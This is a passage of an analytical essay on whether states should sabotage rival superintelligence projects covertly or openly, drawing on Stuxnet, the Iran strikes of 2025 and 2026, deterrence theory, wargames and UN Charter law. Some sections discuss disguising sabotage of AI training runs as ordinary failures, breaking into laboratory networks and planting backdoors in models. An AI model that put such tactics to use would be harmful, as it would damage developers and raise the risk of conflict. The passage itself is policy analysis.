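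The two strikes of April 2024, neither of which Israel claimed, show that silence alone does not always keep retaliation small. The Damascus strike was highly visible and killed senior Iranian officers in a diplomatic building, and Iran's leaders evidently felt they had to respond openly. The strike near Isfahan did little damage, and Iranian officials could dismiss it.

An open attack does not always lead to a large response either. Iran answered the openly declared American strikes of June 2025 by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East, and said that it had matched the number of bombs the United States dropped. It gave advance notice through Qatar, and nobody was killed. President Trump thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire within hours. Iran attacked openly but gave its warning in private, and this secrecy helped limit escalation because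 Iran's leaders could present the attack to their public as revenge while making sure that it would not hurt anyone.

The 2026 campaign had much larger aims, including overthrowing the Iranian government. Leaders who expect to be overthrown have little to gain from restraint, and Iran attacked targets in several Gulf countries. Its response is very weak evidence of how it would have answered another open raid on three nuclear sites.

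These cases can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the hidden attacks were also mostly smaller, killed fewer people and had narrower aims. Iran had other grievances in 2012, when Western sanctions were cutting into its oil sales. Its military position also changed a great deal between Stuxnet and 2026. The table leaves out any undiscovered attacks Iran may have made in response to covert ones.

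Attackers also choose when to be secretive, and a government that wants a limited clash will tend to pick a small target and keep quiet about it. If the clash then stays limited, the choice of target may explain that as much as the secrecy does. Weeks makes a similar point about the wars Carson studies, where leaders' own earlier choices helped determine the risk of escalation.

### What surveys and wargames add

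Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one feature of an attack and keep the rest the same. In a 2019 study, *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which an enemy attacked the United States, and varied whether the attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the harm was comparable.

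That finding is about the choice of weapon. Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin came closer to testing secrecy in a 2023 survey experiment on cyber and physical attacks. They varied the weapon, the damage, how certain the government was about who had attacked, and how long it took to find out. The covertness of the attack affected support for retaliation more than anything else they varied, while the scale of the damage made no clear difference. This supports Carson's intuition, but it measures doubt about the attacker's identity. It doesn't show what happens when everybody knows who did it but the attacker won't admit it, as with Stuxnet today.

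Surveys also ask the public, which does not decide whether to retaliate, while wargames can have officials and other experts make that decision. Schneider studied six international crisis games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional fighting had begun. They worried that such operations would escalate the crisis, yet they tended to respond to cyberattacks with restraint. If real governments behave the same way, they may overestimate the danger of using cyber weapons.

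A later wargame gives more cause for concern. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer simulated a nuclear crisis with 580 players and published the results in 2023. Some teams had a secret cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable to one. Fear of this vulnerability did not push teams to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their own cyber weapon too much and mounted more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. A government confident that it could secretly cripple a rival's AI project might likewise take risks it would otherwise avoid.

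Players in a wargame do not lose real cities or elections, and none of these studies involved a rival on the verge of superintelligence. The studies make it plausible that people demand less revenge for cyberattacks, and for attacks whose author is uncertain, when the attack itself is the main grievance. They are much less informative about a victim that believes it is about to lose its independence.

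### How secrecy can cause escalation

An attacker that hides its role also makes it easier for the victim to blame the wrong party. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The United States had not retaliated by the time they were identified. A government that believed a rival was weeks from superintelligence might not wait as long.

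Accidents can look like sabotage too. When the battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in 1898, a US naval inquiry blamed a mine, and the public outcry helped push the United States into war with Spain. A 1976 study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the cause was probably a fire on board. AI training runs often fail by accident, and developers could mistake these failures for sabotage.

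A simple calculation shows how a crisis makes this worse. Let *p* be the probability that a rival is sabotaging the project, as the developer's government sees it before a training run goes wrong. Let *s* be the chance that a sabotaged run disappoints and *h* the chance that an honest run does. After a disappointing run, the government should put the probability of sabotage at

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*h*).

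Suppose *s* is 80 per cent and *h* is 20 per cent. In calm times, with *p* at 10 per cent, one bad run raises the probability of sabotage to 31 per cent, and the government would probably order an investigation. In a crisis, with *p* at 50 per cent, the same bad run raises it to 80 per cent, and some officials would want to retaliate. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more a government already suspects its rival, the more likely it is to blame the rival for ordinary bad luck.

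A saboteur cannot fully control when its work is discovered. Intruders may plant malicious software in a quiet year, and the victim may find it during a confrontation over Taiwan, when it would look like preparation for war. Calling off the operation might not prevent this. Stuxnet kept running after its makers lost contact with it in 2010.

A secret contest is also harder to end than a public one. After an open strike, the attacker can say that it has finished and name its terms, as Trump did in June 2025, but a government that denies attacking can't publicly promise to stop. The limited wars Carson describes had visible boundaries, such as national borders, that both sides could respect without discussing them. AI development has no obvious equivalent. Because a developer can often recover from sabotage in days or weeks, the attacker may also have to repeat it, risking exposure each time.

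Secrecy may even encourage attacks by making them seem safe. Carson acknowledged in his interview with E-International Relations that collusion creates a moral hazard, since a state that expects its enemy to keep the secret has less reason to stay out. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related argument about AI in *The Manhattan Trap*. A state might judge that a limited cyber or conventional attack on a superintelligence project was unlikely to provoke full-scale retaliation, and so be more willing to attempt one.

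Even if each covert operation is less likely to start a war than an open strike, secrecy can raise the total risk if it leads governments to attack more often. Suppose that one open strike has a 15 per cent chance of starting a war and one covert operation has a 2 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, ten covert operations have a combined chance of about 18 per cent. Whether secrecy makes war less likely overall therefore depends on how many more attacks governments would make because of it, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

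### The dispute over a "hair-trigger" balance

In a 2025 response to MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Michael Mazarr and a colleague at RAND, an American policy research organisation, made the best-known argument that sabotage would destabilise relations between AI powers. They warned that it could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would watch the other's laboratories obsessively, but neither would know when the real danger had arrived, and one might attack because of a misunderstanding.

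In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single step would clearly justify an attack. If so, a rival that is only slightly ahead does not have to be stopped immediately. Mazarr thinks that neither Washington nor Beijing currently expects a sudden, decisive breakthrough. But he accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that leaders who came to expect such a breakthrough might act rashly.

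Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to the RAND team in AI Frontiers. They agree that poor intelligence and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would tempt governments to attack each other's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM. They argue that MAIM makes this situation safer by encouraging governments to discuss their red lines, agree on ways to verify what the other is doing, and start with mild interference before anything more severe.

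They also partly answer the problem of the missing threshold. They would treat fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement, as a clear reason to intervene. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time for gradual pressure. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks it could take days or weeks. If he is right, governments would have to attack at the first signs of trouble or not at all, which is close to what the RAND team fears.

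Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the race itself creates much of the danger, but sabotage can still make a dangerous race worse. Under their proposal, if a rival ignores demands for transparency and hardens its project against interference, they would take that as ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Yet any developer that has just been sabotaged will want to harden its systems, even if it has no plan to dominate anybody. The attacker could then mistake the effect of its own sabotage for proof that it was right to attack.

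Their case for starting gently is stronger when the interference is open, or when governments explain it to each other in private. They suggest that a rival could learn from the early attacks themselves that it had crossed a line, but this works only if the rival recognises them as attacks. When the Natanz plant was sabotaged, its managers reportedly blamed human error.

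## Whether a hidden attack can deter

Managers who mistake sabotage for human error will correct the supposed error and carry on. While Stuxnet stayed hidden, it could slow enrichment at Natanz but could not deter Iran's leaders from continuing it. A state that wants a rival to abandon an AI project, or never to begin one, needs the rival to notice the attack and draw the right conclusion from it.

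### Disabling one project and deterring the next

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which takes or destroys something regardless of what its owner decides, from coercion, which changes the owner's decision by making him expect harm that he can avoid by complying. In Schelling's example, a prison meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds when few have to go there.

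Sabotage meant to disable an AI project succeeds if it causes a long delay, even if the victim never learns of the attack, while sabotage meant to deter succeeds if later projects never start. One operation can aim at both, but features that help it disable a project, such as passing for an accident, make it a weaker deterrent.

In a critique of MAIM that MIRI published in April 2025, David Abecassis adds a distinction from deterrence theory. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the project fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would leave the other state worse off even if the project succeeded. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and only the top rung of its escalation ladder, attacks on targets unrelated to AI, is clearly punishment. Denial looks a lot like brute force because both wreck the project, and it deters only if the rival foresees the attack before committing itself.

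### What a rival has to know

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws the requirements of a working threat from Schelling. Applied to an AI project, they come to four:

1. A known line. The rival knows what conduct will bring an attack.
2. A known consequence. It knows what the attack would cost, and the cost outweighs what it hopes to gain.
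3. Belief. It thinks the attacker is able and willing to carry out the threat.
4. Assurance. It expects no attack if it stays behind the line.

People tend to forget the last requirement. A government that expects sabotage whether or not it holds back has no reason to hold back.

| Requirement | Sabotage that passes for a fault | Sabotage the rival recognises but nobody admits | Declared attack |
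|---|---|---|---|
| Known line | The rival learns nothing | The rival has to guess from the timing and the target | The attacker can state it |
| Known consequence | The rival sees a disappointing result | The rival sees the damage, but not what might follow | Everyone sees the damage, and the attacker can say what comes next |
| Belief | Nothing to believe | Proves ability, but the silence may suggest limited will | Proves ability and a willingness to run open risks |
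| Assurance | None | Possible in private | Possible in public, though the rival may not trust it |

Declared action does better on every row, but it has a poor record of deterring nuclear programmes. Israel's open bombing of Osirak did not stop Iraq from starting a secret enrichment programme, or Syria from later building the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. The best sign of deterrence is that Iran left its main enrichment sites largely unrepaired after the June 2025 strikes, perhaps for fear of another raid, though it kept digging at Pickaxe Mountain. This record is biased against deterrence, because a government that quietly dropped the idea of a bomb would not appear in it.

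Recognising sabotage did not make Iran stop either: it answered the Natanz explosion of April 2021 by enriching uranium to a higher level.

An open attacker's hardest task is assuring the target that it will be spared if it complies. Powerful states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time, according to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, an introduction to the political scientist Reid Pauly's book of the same name. Pauly thinks targets often resist because they expect punishment even if they comply. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which whatever a state does to make its threat more frightening also makes its promise of restraint harder to believe.

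The 2026 campaign against Iran came after months in which Iran had rebuilt little, though it had also shut out inspectors. Another government could reasonably conclude that partial restraint does little to keep it safe.

### What a failed training run tells its developer

Hidden sabotage gives developers only a weak warning. The developer in the earlier example puts the chance of sabotage at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, before anything goes wrong. Sabotaged runs fail 80 per cent of the time and unsabotaged runs 20 per cent, so each failure multiplies the odds of sabotage by four.

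The last column below assumes that the next run faces the same risk the developer now sees in the past ones.

| Failed runs in a row | Odds of sabotage | Developer's belief in sabotage | Chance it gives the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 74% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 62% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 42% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 27% |

After one failure, the developer still thinks bad luck is more than twice as likely as sabotage. That doubt protects the saboteur from retaliation, but it also makes the failure a poor warning. Repeated failures make the warning clearer but weaken that protection. By the third, the developer has probably realized that somebody is attacking it, and it is also searching its systems for the intruder.

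If the saboteur is more careful, each failure is even weaker evidence of sabotage. When tampering spoils only 40 per cent of runs, a failure doubles the odds of sabotage, and the developer needs two failures to become as suspicious as it previously would have been after one. The table's figures also depend on honest failures being independent of each other. A design error can ruin two runs in succession, and a developer that suspects such an error will learn less from the second failure.

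The numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate doesn't depend on them. A sabotaged run still succeeds one time in five, so a developer that values success at more than five times the cost of a run would go ahead even if it were certain of sabotage. A government that expects superintelligence to settle its future would value success at far more than that. Even a developer that is sure of sabotage may not know who did it, or what it would have to give up to make the attacks stop.

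### Signals that only the target sees

Some secret acts send messages. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) used declassified records to study Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. They found that the opposing superpower and local allies both noticed the interventions and drew conclusions about how determined the sponsor was.

The conclusions were believable because the sponsor of a covert action spends money and weapons it can't get back, and risks a stronger response from the other side and a scandal for its leaders at home. A state that didn't much care about the outcome would be less likely to accept these losses and risks.

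Reviewing the article in *Article Review 76*, O'Rourke (2017) accepts that covert signalling happens but asks why it wouldn't signal weakness. Open intervention requires a state to commit and risk more on each of those counts, so choosing secrecy may show how little it is prepared to risk. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six overt ones. In cases such as Guatemala in 1954, American officials knew that an invasion was more likely to work but didn't think the stakes justified one.

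Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that the audience takes the sponsor's constraints into account. If open force is out of the question, the target compares the covert act with doing nothing, which makes the act look bold. This may hold between nuclear powers. Neither Beijing nor Washington would expect the other to bomb its data centres lightly, so either could well see serious sabotage as a sign of resolve.

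O'Rourke's other question, how the target knows that anyone meant to send a message, is harder to answer for AI. In Angola and Afghanistan, foreign weapons turned up on the battlefield year after year, and the other superpower could hardly take them for an accident. A corrupted training run is easier to mistake for one. The case for covert signalling therefore applies only to sabotage that the victim recognises and the sponsor won't admit, not to sabotage designed to look like a bug, which is the kind that Stuxnet usually inspires.

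Even a successful covert signal reaches only the victim and perhaps its closest intelligence partners, while an open strike on one project warns every government and company that might be planning another. Lonergan points out that those to be deterred may be private firms, whose interests differ from their government's. An intelligence agency could understand a covert message and still not pass it on to the company building the next model.

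### The cost of proving a hidden capability

Instead of attacking, a government could tell its rival that it is able to ruin the next training run. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains why this is difficult. A weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, but a weapon that depends on secrecy may stop working once its owner reveals it. The paper's title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet told the world.

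Unlike a new tank, American methods for disabling North Korean missiles before launch, if they exist as reported, might stop working if North Korea learned about them, because it could repair the flaws they exploit. The United States has lost an advantage this way before. In the 1960s it became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept that ability secret. After a spy ring revealed it to Moscow, the Soviet navy took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of it.

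A bare claim is no solution, since anyone can make one. Proof is more convincing but shows the rival where to look.

Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the rival can counter it. Their earlier article describes two Cold War capabilities, one that the United States concealed and one that it revealed. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses the programme targeted fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change their procedures.

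By this test, access to an AI laboratory's network is one of the worst things to reveal, because it may have taken years to get and a developer could close it in days. A rival that hears about its dependence on a few chip factories or a large power supply can't fix that weakness quickly, and knowing about missiles doesn't stop them. A state can therefore advertise its ability to bomb a data centre far more safely than its ability to hack one, though the rival will then doubt its willingness to attack rather than its ability.

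A middle course is to show what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let Moscow learn that American stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false details about the technology. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recommends the same approach more generally.

A hidden attack would be harder to use as a deterrent against a laboratory. An intruder could show the developer some stolen secrets without explaining how it got them, but the developer would then search everything. Suppose the intruder has five separate ways in, gives one away as proof, and the search uncovers half of the others. The intruder would have two left, and the developer would be much more alert.

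Holmes adds that weapons nobody has practised with tend to perform worse than expected. Stuxnet's makers seem to have rehearsed on a working centrifuge cascade, but a saboteur could hardly build a copy of a rival's whole AI project to practise on. It may therefore not know whether its own attack would work.

Bluffing is easier than sabotage. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden backdoors in American models, or merely claim that it had, and so make the United States reluctant to trust its own systems with military work. Even without an attack, that reluctance could reduce the value of winning the race. The effect would be temporary, though, because the United States would have good reason to examine its models closely, and a state caught bluffing would be less credible the next time it made a threat.

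### MAIM's need for publicity and secrecy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) seeks the benefits of both covert sabotage and openly declared enforcement. It says that each side's readiness to attack "must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. This requires each government to know that the other is ready, to know that the other knows this about it, and so on. Yet the paper also urges states to expand their cyber weapons against AI projects, and it counts it an advantage that the unpredictability of training can hide such attacks and that some leave "few overt signs of intrusion".

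The two aims aren't strictly contradictory. A state could announce a general policy of sabotage and keep each operation secret, much as police forces announce that they use unmarked cars. But a speeding driver is eventually fined and told why, whereas a developer whose run has failed is told nothing, and an attacker who relies on the cover of ordinary failure wants the developer to mistake the cause.

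A state could also rely on the visible rungs of the ladder for deterrence and use covert sabotage only to gain time. This is more coherent, but it gives up one of the ladder's main purposes, which is to let the rival see pressure building and back down. If the rival mistakes the sabotage for bad luck, the first overt attack will surprise it.

### Red lines

Critics of MAIM have mostly objected that it lacks a clear line for when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line. Abecassis argues that this is about as late as a state could react, and that a rival could approach it in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

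Moving the line back doesn't help much. AI systems tend to improve at many things together, so a model built to write software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they often extend its abilities after training has finished. A company could therefore cross a line drawn around dangerous abilities without knowing it. Lonergan, writing outside the MAIM debate, similarly concludes that states will find it easier to deter particular uses of AI than its development, because nobody can yet describe the forbidden system or say what would show that a rival was close.

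In their AI Frontiers reply of September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no state has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but think governments could start with a rough line and refine it in talks. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets but is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

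These examples show that a vague line can deter, but in both of them the response would be unmistakable. Moscow may be unsure which incursion would get an aircraft shot down, but it would certainly notice if one were. With hidden sabotage, the target may be unsure both where the line is and whether anyone has responded. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument therefore works better for open threats than for the covert attacks that MAIM would use first.

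### Seeing what a rival is doing

A threat is also empty if the state making it can't tell when the rival has crossed the line. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to expect trouble:

- The easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, may say little about progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals.
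- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it.
- The work is spread over many laboratories and sites.
- Spying to monitor a project looks the same as spying to steal from it, so the watching itself causes friction.

False alarms and missed detections both damage deterrence. If Washington attacks China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud service, China learns that restraint doesn't protect it. If Washington misses a real bid for superintelligence, it won't act on its threat.

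Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both Arnold and the RAND team that the danger comes from the race itself. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections. Abecassis had already called this circular, because the threat is supposed to bring about inspections but isn't believable without them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's project without revealing its secrets. Arnold replies that these tools don't exist yet, and might not until it is too late.

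The circularity is only partial, because ordinary espionage gives a state some initial information. But pointing out that every AI race has this problem doesn't make the threat more effective. Arnold's objection still holds for the period before inspections begin, when governments would rely on MAIM most.

Abecassis's own remedy is to move the line to something outsiders can watch, such as advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centres. A state could declare such a rule openly and check compliance from a distance. But a rule that applies so early in development would also stop a good deal of harmless and useful AI.

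### Who did it, and whether it would be enough

Wildeford and Delaney list attribution among the things that nuclear deterrence has and MAIM lacks. Part of their argument concerns attacks by AI systems rather than attacks on AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the rest by pointing out that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A developer that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start, even if it doesn't know who would do it.

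That is right about discouragement but not about assurance. A government that wants the sabotage to stop has to know whose demands to meet, and it can't get a promise of safety from an attacker it hasn't identified. Since Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to lead to negotiation, they need attribution more than they admit, at least between the two governments.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states would carry out threats of sabotage. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that the United States might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite essentially the same kind of threat as proof that ambiguity works. If it deters attacks on the American power grid, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. Secrecy might make China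 more willing to attack, but it would also leave Washington less sure that it had received a warning.

Abecassis thinks the threat would be too weak to deter even if everyone believed it. He expects sabotage only to delay a project, and he thinks a state would accept delay for a chance at world dominance. In the tabletop exercises he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept building more slowly. He admits that this is a limited sample. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping the race, because it could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. They also doubt that any state would press on regardless if it foresaw determined resistance, but they give no evidence for this beyond the logic of the threat. Slowing a rival has some value, but it isn't deterrence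 if the rival keeps building.

Delaney has since estimated the odds of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 per cent that it would then attack and cause at least six months' delay, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down. The product is about 25 per cent. The first two steps alone give 42 per cent, so by his figures attacks that delay the project are considerably more likely than attacks that also change American policy. He treats the three steps as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and they cover everything from hacking to nuclear strikes, so they can't show what the combined figure would be if China kept its role hidden.

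## How open and secret attacks are justified and judged

A government can sabotage a rival's project in secret without explaining why it was entitled to. If it attacks openly, it has to justify the attack to other governments, and they will judge its explanation against the Charter of the United Nations.

### The rules on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) explains the two exceptions. The first is force that the Security Council authorises, as it did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Authorisation takes nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

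The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs" and lets other states help the victim, which is called collective self-defence. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that the victim must ask for this help. Any state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately, and the force must be necessary and proportionate.

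Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before it is attacked. On the strictest reading of Article 51, it must wait until the attack has begun. Many lawyers also allow force against an imminent attack. They often cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". On a third, more permissive view, a threat is imminent when the last chance to stop it is about to pass, even if the attack might be years away. A preventive strike on a weapons programme is usually lawful only if this third view is right.

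### Israel's case in 1981

Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador, made an early version of the last-chance argument to the UN Security Council five days after the Osirak raid. He called the bombing an act of self-preservation under Article 51 and reasoned as follows:

1. Iraq had declared itself at war with Israel since 1948 and rejected every peace settlement.
2. The reactor, its fuel and its laboratories would have let Iraq build nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s.
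3. Israel had asked Iraq's European suppliers to stop, and they had not.
4. The reactor was due to start within weeks. Bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, so Israel had to act first.

Blum quoted a 1952 lecture by Humphrey Waldock, who had since become president of the International Court of Justice. Waldock had said that the Charter could not require a state to let its assailant strike "the first and perhaps fatal blow". But he was describing an assailant about to strike. Iraq had no bomb, and Blum's deadline was based on when the reactor would start rather than on when Iraq would attack.

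Iraq's foreign minister, who spoke before Blum, told the Council that international inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material at the site in January. He asked for mandatory sanctions and an end to American military aid to Israel.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981), adopted unanimously, condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It noted that Iraq had accepted inspections while Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it affirmed every state's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology. It also considered Iraq entitled to redress from Israel, which had acknowledged responsibility, but it imposed no sanctions. Because Israel had announced the raid, Iraq did not have to prove who carried it out.

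Some governments were as concerned about Israel's reasons for bombing Iraq's reactor as about the raid itself. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had said Israel would bomb the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. Ireland's representative told the UN Security Council that Israel's claim to a right to act similarly in future was "deeply worrying".

### The justifications of June 2025

Iran's record with inspectors was much worse than Iraq's had been in 1981. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's governing board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution criticising Iran, according to UN Geneva (2025). In the resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The board added that the agency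 could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, and that this raised questions for the Security Council.

An attacker could cite the finding, but it didn't authorise force. Many of the unanswered questions concerned a programme that the agency believed had ended in the early 2000s. In the same resolution, the board supported a diplomatic solution, including the talks then under way between the United States and Iran.

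Israel cited the finding within a week. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danon (2025) forwarded to the Security Council a letter from Gideon Sa'ar, Israel's foreign minister. Sa'ar described an "existential and imminent threat" and "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. He argued from self-defence throughout but never named Article 51.

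He had a better case than Blum in one respect, because Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024. But those attacks had ended months earlier, and he justified much of the operation by Iran's progress towards a bomb. As in 1981, the window he described was Israel's opportunity to attack. Neither Israel nor the United States had presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

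The American justification depended on Israel's, since the United States could not help Israel exercise a right of self-defence that Israel did not have. In the United States' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), Dorothy Shea told the Council that her government had acted in collective self-defence of Israel, solely against Iran's nuclear programme, after exhausting peaceful measures. Shea mentioned close coordination with Israel but no Israeli request. Her claim to have exhausted peaceful measures is also open to doubt, since Davenport notes that American and Iranian negotiators were about to hold a sixth round of talks when Israel attacked. A critique in Just Security found the claim of collective self-defence unconvincing.

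Iran also claimed self-defence, with Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi invoking Article 51 on 13 June to justify its retaliation, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Since every party claimed self-defence, the claim alone was little help in judging who was right.

Other governments often avoided the legal question. Britain told the Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" a serious threat and that British forces had not taken part, but did not say whether the strikes were lawful. President Emmanuel Macron, however, said that France shared the aim of stopping an Iranian bomb but that "there is no legality" in the American strikes. Grossi told the Council that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

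### A different argument in 2026

Iran had rebuilt little of its nuclear programme by February 2026, which made an imminent nuclear threat harder to claim, so the American government relied on another argument. In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), sent ten days after the bombing began, Ambassador Michael Waltz called the new campaign "the latest stage" of an ongoing war with Iran. The aims he gave also went beyond the nuclear programme, to protecting American forces, allies and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Meletis (2026) reports that Israel sent a letter the same day, also invoking Article 51 and citing a threat to its existence.

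Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, set out the theory in full on 21 April, in a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that attacks by Iran and its allied militias had started the conflict years earlier, and that the ceasefire of June 2025 had only paused it, since nobody had declared the conflict over and all sides kept preparing to fight. He concluded that a state in a continuing conflict does not have to show that a new attack is imminent each time it uses force. The American government expressly did not rely on imminence, which Sa'ar had invoked in 2025.

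Two steps in this argument are doubtful. Rubinstein took the rule about imminence from a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan, who was discussing armed groups, and applied it to a state. He also borrowed a test from the International Committee of the Red Cross for deciding when a conflict has ended. That test determines how long the laws of war protect civilians and prisoners, which is a good reason to be slow to declare a conflict over, but there is much less reason to be slow when the result is permission to resume bombing. Rubinstein denied confusing the question of how long those protections last with the question of whether a state may resume bombing, and maintained that the campaign was necessary and proportionate anyway.

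He kept part of the last-chance argument, writing in a footnote that the last effective opportunity to defend a population from a nuclear attack by a "rogue regime" would come before the regime had a weapon.

Critics in Just Security called the continuing conflict a "red herring", because Washington had not shown that Iran had carried out an armed attack on the United States or Israel. That goes rather far, given Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024. The stronger objection is that those attacks were over. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, a lawyer who had helped draft earlier American letters to the Council reviewed Waltz's letter. More than 100 experts in international law signed a letter saying that the strikes violated the UN Charter, according to Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also condemned the attack,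 citing the Charter's ban on force, as DW's *Did the US‑Israel strikes on Iran break international law?* (2026) reports.

### What governments accepted

Governments were much less critical than the lawyers. Canada and Australia supported the American action. Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part, and did not take a position on its legality. Oman, which had been mediating between Washington and Tehran, called it a violation of international law, according to Fortune (2026). Saudi Arabia and several other Arab states instead condemned Iran for retaliating.

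The Security Council also condemned Iran's attacks on seven neighbouring states, voting 13 to none on 11 March, with China and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 2026). The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026) reports that 135 other states co-sponsored Bahrain's resolution. A competing Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire received four votes, with two against and nine abstentions, so it would have failed even without an American veto. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and advocacy organisation, accused Council members of a double standard because few of them had condemned the original attack in similar terms.

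The vote does not show that the Council thought the American and Israeli campaign was lawful. Iran had attacked countries that were not bombing it, and a government could object to that whatever it thought of how the war began. Silence does not amount to approval either. Just Security suggests that Canada and others feared American tariffs and threats, and that European governments depended on American protection against Russia.

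Iran was also an unpopular victim. In June 2026, after two bombing campaigns against Iran, the IAEA's board again recalled the country's non-compliance, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions (IAEA, 2026).

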